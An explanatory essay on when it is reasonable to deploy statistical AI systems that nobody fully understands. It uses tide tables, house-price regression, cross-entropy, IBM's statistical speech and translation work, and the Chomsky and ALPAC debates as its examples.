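# Deploying statistical AI systems before their mechanisms are understood

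## The question and the terms it needs

A statistical AI system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from patterns in data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots, translation programs and software that reads medical scans are examples. Their developers can measure how well they perform but usually cannot fully explain why. Often nobody can fully explain what the system imitates either, such as how a person understands a sentence. People use these systems anyway. The question is when a hospital, a company or a government is right to use a system because it performs well, even though nobody can fully explain why it does.

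The usual way of building such systems doesn't require anyone to explain how they work at any step. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe this process for a neural network, a mathematical function made of many simple connected units. Researchers choose the network's overall shape. A computer then adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, to bring its outputs as close as possible to the correct answers in a set of training examples. Next, the researchers test the network on examples they held back. If it does well, they accept it and usually deploy it. Otherwise, they change some settings and train it again.

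### Models, mechanisms and explanations

A *statistical model* is a model whose numerical settings, or parameters, are learned from data rather than set by a person. A straight line fitted to past house sales to predict price from floor area is a statistical model with two parameters, its slope and its height at zero floor area. The weights of a neural network are also parameters, but there are far more of them.

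A *mechanism* is the parts of a system and the way they interact to produce its behaviour. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives the example of a cell making proteins. The parts include ribosomes and messenger RNA, which carries a gene's instructions. The interactions include the RNA binding to the ribosome and moving through it. Someone with *mechanistic understanding* of a system can name its parts and also work out what it would do in new conditions, and why.

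*Explanation* is harder to define. Broadly, an explanation links something to what brings it about, and Erasmus and colleagues argue that in this broad sense neural networks are already explainable. Their main example is a network that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density (dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer). Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms. On 8,977 others, it matched the radiologists' classification 77% of the time, or 87% when the only options were dense and not dense. To show why it classified a particular image as dense, one can list every weight, connection and input value and derive the output by arithmetic. Erasmus and colleagues count this as an explanation, however long it is. It doesn't give most people understanding, which depends on the reader as well as on the explanation.

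Some philosophers reply that an account is not a proper explanation if it doesn't improve its audience's understanding. This disagreement matters less than it seems to when deciding whether to use a system. People who complain that nobody can explain a network usually mean that nobody can follow the arithmetic, not that it is missing, so the explanation in dispute is one that its audience can follow.

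The mammogram network is an *opaque model*, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even when they can inspect every parameter. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes the weights as open to inspection but impossible to survey. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that the central obstacle to a theory of such networks is complexity rather than opacity, because researchers can record every weight and every training step. They describe much the same situation but reserve "opacity" for things that are hidden. A company can also keep its weights secret, but publishing them would not make the model easier to follow.

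An *interpretable model* is simple enough in form that a person can follow how it reaches its outputs. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, use additive models as their example. Such a model gives each input its own curve and adds up the contributions, so a doctor can look at the part for pneumonia and read off whether patients who have it get a high risk score. Even then, inspection leaves some questions open. Whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in real use is one that Bordt and colleagues say needs separate measurement. (Whether an interpretable model has to be less accurate than an opaque one is a dispute of its own.)

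A *post hoc explanation* is an account of an opaque model's output that a second method produces afterwards. If a model turns down a loan application, for example, one common method searches for the smallest change to the application that would have led to approval. Other methods mark the pixels in a scan that most affected its classification. Bordt and colleagues compare all of these to ordinary statistics, because a post hoc explanation reduces a complicated function to something short, much as an average reduces a mass of data to one number, and both leave things out. They also note that the various methods for ranking inputs by importance give very different results, so the methods cannot all be measuring the same kind of importance.

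### Three things that people may not understand

The complaint "nobody understands how it works" can be about the human ability or natural process that a system imitates, the trained model itself, or why the training method succeeds. Someone can easily understand one of these without understanding another. For example, anyone can follow a line fitted to house sale prices without knowing why buyers pay what they pay. A linguist with a complete theory of human translation might still not know why a neural translation program produced a particular sentence.

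Scientists also cannot simply read a trained network as a theory of its subject. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that a trained network's formula generally has no intelligible interpretation in terms of the system it models. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses what the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is about. Sullivan holds that this lack of evidence, rather than the model's complexity, limits what scientists can understand by using the model.

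The procedure for training a neural network is public. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* points out that students in a first course often have to program it themselves. But researchers lack an account of why it works as well as it does. Simon and colleagues believe that a theory is on its way, yet they concede that the current methods came largely from trial and error and that theory plays little role in daily practice. Stein and Raidl are less hopeful that all of it can be explained. They separate "prediction opacity", which concerns the trained model, from "learning opacity", which concerns the training process, and they trace learning opacity to properties of training itself. Small differences in the starting weights can lead to very different results, each adjustment affects the next, and the whole process depends on the training data. Since networks could not learn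 in the same way without these properties, some of the opacity may be permanent.

In the older debate, over programs such as IBM's statistical translation system of around 1990, critics mostly objected that the builders had no account of how people understand and translate language. Today's debate, over the large language models behind chatbots, is mostly about how the trained model works. An argument that is relevant to one debate can be irrelevant to the other. "Aeroplanes do not flap their wings" is a fair reply to someone who insists that a translation program must work the way people do. It does not address the worry that nobody understands how the program works, because engineers do understand how aeroplanes work.

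### Tide tables and the dredged harbour

Tides are a good small example because people can predict them either by fitting a formula to a harbour's past records or by calculating from the physics.

A tide table lists the times and heights of high and low water at a port. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes such tables, and NOAA's *What are Harmonic Constituents?* sets out the method. It adds up 37 cosine curves, each of which matches one cycle in the motions of the Earth, Moon and Sun. The largest lunar curve, M2, peaks twice every 24 hours and 50 minutes. Without the corrections that adjust the curves to a given year and starting date, the height of the water at time *t* is

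*h(t) = H₀ + Σ Hᵢ cos(aᵢt − κᵢ)*

Here *H₀* is the average level, *aᵢ* is the speed of curve *i*, *Hᵢ* is the curve's height and *κᵢ* is its time lag. The table relies partly on theory, since astronomy gives the form of the formula and the speeds. The heights and lags differ from harbour to harbour and have to come from local measurements, which take at least 30 days, or a full year to observe all 37 cycles directly. These measurements supply two numbers per curve, 74 in all. The formula has no separate terms for the depth of the harbour, the shape of its shores or the friction of its bed, so their effects are combined in the 74 numbers.

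The alternative is a physical model. Parker (2007), in *Tidal Analysis and Prediction*, a manual for NOAA, calls the fitted table a "statistical technique" and contrasts it with a computer model that divides the waterway into small cells. Given the depth and shoreline, the computer uses the equations of moving water to calculate, step by step, how the tide travels up from the sea. This method also depends on records. NOAA's *Prediction of the Tides* says that the positions of the Moon and Sun alone are not enough, because too many local influences are uncertain or unknown. According to LibreTexts' *Tide Prediction*, predictions from theory come close to the real tides, but not close enough for mariners. In practice, a harbour model takes the tide at its seaward entrance from a fitted formula, and modellers often tune its friction to local measurements.

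Parker judges that the fitted table is usually more accurate where a gauge has many years of records, and it takes far less work. The physical model is better for places with no gauge, because it gives predictions at thousands of points, and for times when a river flood or storm surge alters the tide.

If engineers dredge the harbour, the 74 numbers still describe it as it was, and staff can't use them to calculate beforehand what the deeper channel will do. If the tide then changes significantly, Parker advises computing new numbers from a new record, preferably at least a year long. Each year staff compare the predicted high and low waters with the observed ones, and if the gap is growing, they look for changes in depth or shoreline. This check can detect the problem without any physics, but only after the tide has changed.

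This happened at Wilmington, North Carolina, a port about 47 km up the Cape Fear River estuary. Familkhalili and Talke (2016) modelled the channel as 7 m deep in 1888 and 15.5 m in 2015 in *The Effect of Channel Deepening on Tides and Storm Surge*. Over that time the average difference between high and low water at Wilmington doubled to 1.55 m, while near the sea it grew by only 0.07 m after the 1920s. The height of the M2 curve, the main lunar curve, rose from about 0.35 m to about 0.65 m, so a table from the 1880s that nobody had refitted would now put it at little more than half its true height.

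Familkhalili and Talke built a simplified physical model of the estuary and adjusted its friction until it matched the tides of 1976. With the same friction and the channel dimensions of 1888 and 2015, the model also matched the measured tides of those years well. When they changed only the depth, from its 1888 value to its 1975 value, the larger daily range in the model rose from 0.86 m to 1.57 m. Changing the width as well added just 0.11 m. Depth matters this much because the effect of friction on a tide wave is inversely proportional to the water's depth, so doubling the depth acts much like halving the friction.

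This is good evidence, but it comes from hindsight, since the researchers already had the tide records for the years they were reproducing. They also say that their rather high friction setting probably makes up for things the model leaves out, such as marsh plants and uneven depths. An engineer planning a dredging project has no later record to check against, but can still enter the new depth into the physical model and get a prediction, which isn't possible with the fitted table because it has no input for depth.

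The table's *track record*, meaning its measured performance in tests and past use, comes from before the harbour changed. This is an example of *distribution shift*, AI researchers' term for a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. When this happens with tides, people can turn to a second model, the equations of moving water, but nobody has an equivalent for human language.

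### Explaining one output or the whole model, and to whom

A *global* explanation covers how a model behaves in general. A *local*, or single-case, explanation covers one output or a small group of them. Erasmus and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that has learned to return a number's absolute value (the number without any minus sign). The simpler explanation "the output equals the input" is entirely correct for positive inputs but fails for −3.

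Similarly, an applicant who is refused a loan may learn that a slightly higher income would have led to approval. That explanation can be accurate and still be of no use to the next applicant because, as Bordt and colleagues stress, explanations of this type hold only for the individual case. An additive model provides a general explanation through its curves and an individual one through the contributions to each patient's score. With an opaque model, people often have only explanations of single cases.

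The audience matters as much as the scope. A network's engineer may understand things about it that the radiologist who uses it and the patient do not. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) observes that nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to acquire a computer scientist's expertise, yet many AI researchers build explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. Bordt and colleagues think this is partly unavoidable, because most popular explanation methods require training in data science to interpret correctly. They make an exception for counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the system to produce another result.

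The two audiences also need different information. An engineer looking for a fault that affects thousands of applicants needs to know how the model treats whole classes of cases. Learning that one applicant was refused for falling just short on income helps the engineer little, but it can help that applicant decide whether to contest the decision or apply again next year.

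## How a statistical model divides the explained from the unexplained

A statistical model accounts for part of the variation in its data and treats the rest, called the *residual*, as chance. "Chance" here means only that the model doesn't explain the variation, which may still have causes. For example, a tide table has no input for the weather, so a storm surge ends up in its residual, although meteorologists understand quite well what causes storms.

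Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model therefore has a reason to ask what its residual contains, but this is hard to find out for language models.

### Four house sales

Suppose that four houses sell at these (invented) prices, and that someone fits a straight line to predict price from floor area.

| Floor area (m²) | Price (thousands) | Price on the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 150 | 140 | +10 |
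| 90 | 170 | 180 | −10 |
| 110 | 210 | 220 | −10 |
| 130 | 270 | 260 | +10 |

The usual method, least-squares regression, picks the line that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. Here the line rises by 2 thousand per square metre. To measure the total variation, take the gap between each price and the average price of 200, square it and add up the four results, which gives 8,400. The same calculation for the prices on the line gives 8,000. The squared residuals add up to 400. So

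*total variation = explained + residual*, or 8,400 = 8,000 + 400.

The two parts always add up exactly for a line fitted this way. A statistician would say floor area "explains" 95% of the variation in price.

Now suppose the smallest and largest houses have gardens and the other two do not. If the model gets a second input for gardens, the best fit adds 20 thousand for a garden and every residual falls to zero, so gardens account for all of the 400 that the first model treated as chance.

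However, if the same two houses also have green doors, an input for door colour would fit just as well, even though painting a door green would not add 20 thousand to a house's price. "Explained" here means only that the price varies with the input. A perfect fit is also weak evidence when the model has three adjustable numbers and only four sales to match. More sales would help separate the effects of gardens and doors only if some houses had one without the other.

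### Cross-entropy, the same division for language

A language model gives a probability to each word that could come next. Words can't be subtracted from one another, so researchers measure the model's error as surprise, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A word with probability 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise, and a word with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. The average surprise per word over a long text is the model's *cross-entropy*. Developers train today's large language models by reducing cross-entropy.

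Write *p* for the true probabilities and *q* for the model's. Then

*H(p,q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)*

The first term on the right, *H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)*, is the entropy. It is the average surprise of a predictor that uses the true probabilities, and no predictor can do better in the long run. The second term, *D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]*, is the average extra surprise from using *q* instead of *p*. It is never negative and is zero only when *p* and *q* match. The identity follows from replacing log *q* with log *p* − log (*p*/*q*).

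For example, suppose three words can come next, with true probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and a model gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The entropy is 1.5 bits. The model's average surprise is 1.75 bits, so 0.25 bits of it come from the model's incorrect probabilities.

That calculation was possible only because the example included the true probabilities. With real text, researchers have the model's probabilities and a sample of what people wrote, which is enough to estimate the sum *H(p,q)* but not to split it into its parts. For example, suppose a fair coin produces one long string of heads and tails, and a second string alternates between heads and tails. A model that ignores order and gives each side a probability of 1/2 scores exactly 1 bit per symbol on both, although the whole bit is due to chance in the first string and to a pattern the model missed in the second.

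A model that uses the previous symbol can expose the difference, because it would score zero bits on the alternating string and still 1 bit on the coin. But if several more sophisticated models fail to improve the score, researchers still cannot conclude that only chance is left, because they may not have tried the right model.

There is an exception when people build the source of the text themselves. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) describes the first task of IBM's speech recognition group, which Frederick Jelinek ran from 1972. The task was to recognise sentences from an artificial grammar. At each step a computer picked a path through a diagram at random, and then a word from a list, which gave sentences like "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol". Because the group had written the grammar, it could use the grammar's true probabilities as the model,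 so *D* was zero. The remaining difficulty was a *perplexity* of about 7. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the entropy or cross-entropy, and a value of 7 means roughly that predicting the next word is as hard as choosing among seven equally likely words.

Around 1978 the group moved to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Nobody had written a grammar for these sentences. Jelinek recalls that one linguist offered to "just make a little grammar" and never did. The group instead estimated the chance of each word from the two words before it, a method called a *trigram* model. A *bigram* model uses only the previous word.

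IBM's later translation project shows how much regularity a simple model can leave in its residual. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) reports that its English text had a perplexity of about 78 under a bigram model and about 9 under a trigram model still in preparation. That is a fall from 6.3 to 3.2 bits per word, so about half of what the bigram model left to chance was predictable from one more word of context. The drop is steep, and Brown and colleagues do not say whether the trigram model was trained on this text, which would make its perplexity misleadingly low. Even if the figure of 9 is right, it does not show how much of the remaining 3.2 bits is true chance.

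### The noisy channel

IBM's speech recogniser used a *noisy-channel model*, which treats sound as a distorted version of a hidden message. Claude Shannon had set out the idea in 1948 in his theory of communication. In the obituary *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman (2010) credits Jelinek with persuading speech and language researchers to return to it. Given a recorded sound *A*, the recogniser looked for the string of words *W* that made *P(A|W) P(W)* largest, where *P(A|W)* is the probability of that sound given those words and *P(W)* is the probability that someone would say those words at all.

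Brown and colleagues applied the same formula to translation from French to English. Their system treats a French sentence *F* as if it had started out as an English sentence *E* and a translator had then turned it into French. The task is to recover the English. Bayes' rule gives

*Pr(E|F) = Pr(E) Pr(F|E) / Pr(F)*

The French sentence is fixed, so *Pr(F)* is the same for every candidate, and the system only has to find the *E* that maximizes *Pr(E) Pr(F|E)*. No pair of sentences gets a probability of zero. A French sentence about brushing one's teeth could in principle be a translation of "President Lincoln was a good lawyer", but the probability is tiny.

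Treating a French sentence as if it began in English is useful, even if French speakers don't work that way, because it splits translation between two models. The translation model, *Pr(F|E)*, can be crude about grammar because it is mainly used to identify which English words could lie behind the French ones. The language model, *Pr(E)*, assigns higher probability to arrangements of those words that look like English. Training it requires only English text, which is far easier to collect than translations.

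### The language model and the bag of words

A trigram model comes from counting. Researchers count how often each word follows each pair of words in a large body of text and divide by how often the pair occurs. But many perfectly good sequences never turn up in the text, however large it is. Plain counting would give them a probability of zero, and Jelinek points out that the recogniser would then be certain to make an error whenever someone spoke one. The IBM group therefore mixed three estimates:

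*P(w₃|w₁,w₂) ≈ λ₃ f(w₃|w₁,w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃|w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)*

Here *f* is a relative frequency from the counts, and the weights *λ* add up to 1. A word that never followed a given pair of words can still get some probability from its frequency after the second word of the pair, or from its overall frequency.

To see how much such a model captures, Brown and colleagues scrambled the words of English sentences and had a computer search for the most probable order, using a trigram model built for speech recognition. From a random sample of 100 sentences, they took the 38 with fewer than 11 words, because the number of possible orders grows so fast with length (ten different words have 3,628,800). The computer recovered 24 of the 38 exactly and put another 8 in a different order with the same meaning. The other 6 were garbage. For example, "In our organization research has two missions" became "In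 our missions research organization has two".

The model recovered a lot of word order from counts of three-word sequences, without using grammatical categories such as noun, verb or subject. The result applies only to short sentences, though, and Brown and colleagues had no doubt that the model would have done worse on longer ones.

### The translation model, on one sentence

In the translation model, each English word produces some number of French words, possibly none. Brown and colleagues call this number the word's *fertility*. An *alignment* is a record of which English word produced which French word. A French word tends to appear in roughly the same part of the sentence as the English word that produced it, but it can be displaced, which Brown and colleagues call *distortion*.

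Their worked example pairs "John does beat the dog" with "Le chien est battu par Jean", which literally means "The dog is beaten by John". One alignment of the two sentences follows.

| English word and its position | Fertility | French words and their positions |
|---|---|---|
| John (1) | 1 | Jean (6) |
| does (2) | 0 | none |
| beat (3) | 2 | est (3), battu (4) |
| the (4) | 1 | Le (1) |
| dog (5) | 1 | chien (2) |
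| (empty word) | 1 | par (5) |

The empty word is a device for French words that no English word accounts for. To get the probability of this alignment, the system multiplies one fertility probability for each row by one translation probability for each French word:

*Pr(1|John) Pr(Jean|John) × Pr(0|does) × Pr(2|beat) Pr(est|beat) Pr(battu|beat) × Pr(1|the) Pr(Le|the) × Pr(1|dog) Pr(chien|dog) × Pr(1|empty) Pr(par|empty)*

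In the tables of the 1990 paper, "the" has fertility 1 with probability 0.871 and produces "le" with probability 0.610, so it contributes a factor of about 0.53. The system then multiplies by the distortion probabilities, which depend only on the positions of the English and French words and the length of the French sentence. For "John", this is the probability that the first English word produces the last word of a six-word French sentence.

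A linguist would explain "est", "par" and the move of John to the end by a single fact, that the French sentence is in the passive voice. The model has no passive construction, so it treats the extra word, the unexplained "par" and each change of position as separate chance events and multiplies their probabilities together. It can still handle the sentence, but it gives it a lower probability than a model with a passive construction could.

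### Estimating the numbers without knowing the alignments

The researchers could have estimated all these probabilities by counting if people had marked the alignments by hand, but they had only a *parallel corpus*, a large body of text paired with its translation, with no alignments marked. Canadian law requires parliament to keep its proceedings, known as Hansard, in both French and English. The IBM group obtained about 100 million words of the English and the matching French, and extracted some three million sentence pairs with a program that compared sentence lengths. About 99% of the pairs were translations of each other.

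The group used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm for this, as it already did for speech. The algorithm starts with a guess at the probabilities and uses it to calculate how likely each alignment is. It then counts again, weighting each alignment by its likelihood, to get new probabilities, and repeats the process.

A small example with two sentence pairs, "the dog" with "le chien" and "the cat" with "le chat", shows why this works. It leaves out fertility and distortion. At the start, every English word produces each of the three French words with probability 1/3. All alignments are then equally likely, so each French word counts half towards each English word in its pair. "The" gets a half count from "le" in both pairs, but only one half count each from "chien" and "chat", so its probability of producing "le" rises to 1/2. Because "the" is now more likely to produce "le" than "chien",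 more of the count for "chien" goes to "dog" in the second round. After that round, "the" produces "le" with probability 3/5, and "dog" produces "chien" with probability 4/7, up from 1/3 at the start. Further rounds push both probabilities towards 1.

Each round makes the observed sentence pairs more probable under the model, which is equivalent to lowering their average surprisal. The procedure can stop at a solution that is only locally the best, and a different starting guess may lead to a different solution.

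In their first experiment, Brown and colleagues used the 9,000 most common words of each language and 40,000 sentence pairs, with no sentence longer than 25 words, as their *Erratum* (1991) specifies. They had to estimate some 81 million parameters, mostly one for each pairing of an English word with a French word, from only about 800,000 words of text in each language. All the starting guesses were uniform, so the model began with almost no information about French or English. Even so, the results for common words were sensible. "The" most often produced "le" or "la". "Not" produced "pas" and "ne" with nearly equal probability and had a fertility of 2 about three-quarters of the time, as expected from the two-part French negative.

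### "Hear" and "bravo"

In the 1990 table, the most probable French translation of "hear" is "bravo", with probability 0.992. The forms of "entendre", the ordinary French verb for hearing, share the remaining 0.008.

Brown and colleagues knew that the model paired "hear" with "bravo" because English-speaking members of parliament show approval by shouting "Hear, hear!" and French-speaking members shout "Bravo!". The fertilities are also consistent with this explanation. "Hear" produces one French word with probability 0.416 and none with probability 0.584, since one "hear" usually produces "bravo" and the other produces nothing.

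In Hansard, 0.992 is a good estimate of the probability that "hear" is translated as "bravo", and replacing it with figures from a dictionary would make the model worse on parliamentary text. For a novel or a phone call, the estimate is badly wrong. The model's surprisal is about 0.01 bits when "hear" is translated as "bravo", but about 7.6 bits when it is translated as "entendre", the everyday translation. In use, the model multiplies the score of any English candidate that contains "hear" as the source of "entendre" by 0.005, so a candidate with a worse English word can easily score higher.

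The fitting procedure does not separate facts about French from facts about the Canadian parliament. Both are regularities in the data, so both count as explained. Training on more Hansard would only make the estimate more precise, and testing on new sentences from Hansard would confirm it. Recognizing the problem requires outside knowledge of parliament's custom of shouting "Hear, hear!" and of how people talk elsewhere.

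Each parameter of IBM's model has a plain meaning, the probability that a given English word produces a given French one, so a person who looks up "hear" can see the oddity at once. The weights of a neural network have no such plain meaning. Even in IBM's model, though, someone has to look up the word, and nobody can read all 81 million entries.

### Searching for a translation, and the 73 sentences

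With both models in place, the system has to find the best English sentence. There are far too many to try, so it keeps a list of partial guesses. For "Jean aime Marie", the list might hold one guess in which "John" produced "Jean" and another in which "loves" produced "aime", with the rest of the sentence still blank. The system repeatedly extends the most promising guesses and stops when a complete one is clearly more promising than every incomplete one. This method is fast enough to use, but it can discard the beginning of the best sentence.

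The second experiment tested the whole system. To keep the experiment manageable, Brown and colleagues cut the vocabulary to 1,000 English and 1,700 French words, estimated the translation model from 117,000 sentence pairs, and used a bigram language model estimated from 570,000 English sentences. Then they had the system translate 73 new French sentences from elsewhere in Hansard.

Four of the results (5%) were identical to the official translation, and 18 had the same meaning in slightly different words. Another 13 were legitimate translations of the French but did not match the official meaning. For example, the system gave "I have received this request in effect" where the official text has "Such a request was made". Brown and colleagues counted these three groups, 35 of the 73 results (48%), as reasonable. Of the rest, 11 made sense in English but did not translate the French, and 27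 were ungrammatical, such as "You need of the whole benefits available".

One of the researchers also corrected the faulty outputs by hand. This took 776 keystrokes, about 60% fewer than the 1,916 needed to type all the official translations from scratch. The researchers noted that this reduces a translator's work by 60% only to the extent that keystrokes measure translation time. The keystroke count leaves out the time spent reading a bad draft and working out what is wrong with it.

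These figures come from an easy test. The official translations averaged only 26 characters, the test text came from the same source as the training text, and the researchers graded their own system. With 73 sentences, sampling error alone is about 11 percentage points either way on the 48%. The pilot does show that a system with no grammar and no dictionary could translate a fair share of short parliamentary sentences. It provides no evidence about how the system would do on other text. (The US government later ran larger tests on a more developed version.)

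### Telling a search error from a modelling error

When the system translates a sentence badly, the fault may lie in the search or in the two models. Brown and colleagues could tell which by calculating the product *Pr(E) Pr(F|E)* for the bad translation and for a good human one, then comparing the results.

Suppose the system's bad translation scores 10⁻¹⁸ and the human translation scores 10⁻²⁰ (invented figures). The search worked, because it found a sentence that scores a hundred times higher than the human translation. The models are at fault, so a faster computer will not help. If the scores are reversed, the search failed, because the system would have chosen the human translation over the bad one if the search had found it.

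The second verdict, a search error, is "not an acquittal" of the models, as Brown and colleagues put it. After engineers repair the search, it may find a third sentence that scores even higher and is also wrong.

This procedure needs only the formula, which the builders wrote, and one good translation from a human translator. So people can diagnose some faults in a translation system while knowing very little about how people translate. Because the score is a product of two factors, they can also compare each factor separately and see whether the language model or the translation model gave the bad sentence a higher score than the good one.

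Brown and colleagues used their ordinary knowledge of French and English to identify what the faulty model was missing, because the comparison does not reveal it. "To go" acts as a unit when it becomes "aller", but their model had to link "aller" to "go" alone and let "to" produce nothing. "Will" and "be" together produce "seront", but the model linked it only to "will". The model also treated "va", "vais" and "vont", all forms of the verb "to go", as unrelated words, so examples of one did not improve its estimates for the others. It placed each French word independently, although the words of a phrase usually move together.

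More data would make the estimates more accurate, and the IBM group had used only about 1% of its data for the translation model. But no amount of text would enable the model to let two English words jointly produce one French word. Columbia University's *The Big Picture/Language Modeling* (2009), a set of lecture slides, says that with unlimited data the estimates approach the true values if the form of the model is right. Most of the remedies the IBM group planned would change the model's form, including word groups, rules for word endings and a grammar estimated from parsed sentences.

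### Ignorance modelling

In speech recognition, *ignorance modelling* means building in what engineers know about speech and using probabilities estimated from recordings for everything else. Price (1994), in *Combining Linguistic with Statistical Methods in Automatic Speech Understanding*, writes that the choice and arrangement of units represent knowledge, while the estimated parameters model "our 'ignorance'", meaning whatever researchers "can't or don't want to model explicitly".

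The speech engineers John Makhoul and Richard Schwartz used much the same division in *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* (1994). They split their account of how speech arises into a "structural model", which contains knowledge of language, and a "statistical variability model". The variability comes from the language itself, from the speaker, and from the microphone, telephone line or background noise.

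Their example is the phrase "grey whales". The structural part includes the facts that speech consists of words and that words consist of basic sounds, or phonemes. "Grey" and "whales" share a vowel, but the two recordings differ, mostly because the neighbouring sounds differ. The recogniser therefore has a separate small model for the vowel in each setting. Each model has three states, corresponding roughly to the beginning, middle and end of the sound. It can stay in a state or move forward but never back, because time runs only one way.

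Every 10 milliseconds, the computer matches the sound to the nearest of 256 stored patterns. Each state in the model has a probability for each pattern, and each step from one state to another has a probability too. No part of the model represents the speaker's tongue, the echo in the room or a head cold, so their effects only spread the probability over more patterns.

Researchers often have good reason to leave some causes unexplained. Mumford (2002), in *Pattern theory*, notes that a listener can understand a sentence without knowing the exact acoustics of the room, and cannot know the speaker's state of mind. It is efficient to give all such irrelevant causes a simplified probability distribution. Another benefit, according to Price, is that a statistical system can keep several possibilities open until it has more evidence. In the rule-based systems of the 1970s, each stage instead made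 a final decision and passed it on, so seven stages that were each 90% accurate gave the right result less than half the time.

The boundary between knowledge and ignorance can also move. Early speech recognisers used one model per phoneme, which left the effect of neighbouring sounds in the residual, although phoneticians had long known about it. *From Signals to Symbols to Meaning* (Zue, 1991) reports that giving each phoneme separate models for its left and right neighbours cut word errors by about 50%. A model's estimated probabilities can absorb known effects that were left out, regularities that nobody has noticed, and true chance, and the numbers look alike in all three cases.

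The probabilities describe only the variation in the recordings that the engineers happened to use, not ignorance in general. In Price's example, users commonly repeat themselves more loudly and distinctly when a recogniser gets their words wrong, sometimes with pauses between the words. This speech is easier for another person to follow but harder for a recogniser to process if its training recordings contain little of it, so the first mistake makes the next one more likely.

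## The argument that science must come before engineering

IBM's researchers built their translation system without any account of how people translate. Many scientists of the time thought this was the wrong way round. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers who build a system without a theory of the task learn nothing that later engineers can use.
2. The task needs abilities, such as knowledge of a language, that engineers cannot give a machine until a theory tells them how.
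3. So work on applications should wait for the theory.

The parts of this argument come from different people with different aims, and a reader can accept one premise and reject the other. In 1969, John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, came closest to stating the whole argument.

### Weaver's code and Chomsky's two sentences

The statistical approach to translation is older than the best-known objections to it. The mathematician Warren Weaver proposed machine translation in a 1949 memorandum. *Stone Soup and the French Room* (Wilks, 1994) describes the idea behind the proposal as treating a foreign language as a code to be cracked. IBM's noisy-channel model, which treats a French sentence as distorted English, is a later version of the same idea.

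By 1956 information theory was so fashionable that its founder, Claude Shannon, was worried. Liberman quotes Shannon's warning that the field's "somewhat artificial prosperity" could collapse overnight once people noticed that words like "entropy" do not solve every problem. The field's prosperity did collapse in language research, which Liberman attributes largely to Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957).

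Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is nonsense but grammatical, with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", which is ungrammatical. He assumed that neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, and concluded that any statistical model would rule out both on identical grounds. If that were right, it would strongly support premise 2, because no amount of counting would teach a machine a distinction that every English speaker can make. In 1969 Chomsky went further and called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion.

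Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out the unstated assumption that a model must give zero probability to anything it has not seen. That is true only if the model uses raw frequencies. IBM's mixture of three estimates avoided the problem. I. J. Good had published another remedy, due partly to Alan Turing, in 1953, four years before Chomsky's book.

Pereira then tested the two sentences on a model that predicts each word from the previous one by way of a hidden class:

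*p(y|x) = Σ p(y|c) p(c|x)*, summed over the classes *c*

Here *x* is the previous word and *y* is the next one. The EM algorithm estimated the model's 16 classes from unlabeled newspaper text. The model can give "green ideas" a sensible probability even if the phrase is missing from the training text, provided that words that behave like "green" often come before words that behave like "ideas". It also has far fewer numbers to estimate, about 320,000 for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, compared with 100 million for a table of all word pairs.

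Pereira's model made Chomsky's grammatical sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one. Because the famous sentence might have appeared in the newspapers used to train the model, the computer scientist Peter Norvig repeated the test in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* with a cruder model and only books printed between 1800 and 1954. He still got a ratio of about 10,000. Norvig also points out that Chomsky's assumption was partly wrong, because every two-word part of the sentences had occurred before, although apparently neither whole sentence had. The linguists Sprouse and colleagues (2018) found a ratio of only about 38 using three-word sequences, but they concede that Chomsky's argument fails for these two strings. The ratios vary widely because the models and texts differ, but all three models give the grammatical order a higher probability.

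This refutes Chomsky's claim about "any statistical model". Probability is still not the same as grammaticality, since a long grammatical sentence can be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. Chomsky was also right that a model that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words will miss some grammatical dependencies. In "She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment", the ending of "fiddles" depends on "she". A trigram model predicts the verb from only the two preceding words, "ever, ever", and a longer window fails too if the speaker adds enough "evers". Norvig accepts this criticism of fixed-window models, but many later statistical models do not work that way.

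Manning (2003) lists other objections from Chomsky, including that probabilities mix knowledge of the world with knowledge of language. For example, "New York" is more common in text than "Dayton, Ohio", but not for any linguistic reason. This is a fair complaint from a linguist who wants a theory of grammar, but the mixture is useful to an engineer building a speech recogniser, because speakers are more likely to say "New York".

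### The ALPAC report

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Pierce, reported on machine translation. The committee found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", as Hirst (2013) recounts, and added that nobody needed it. It recommended spending the research money on computational linguistics instead. According to Liberman, the report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation research. Liberman also quotes a more hopeful passage, in which the committee compared the challenges of language to those of particle physics and noted that the equipment was much cheaper.

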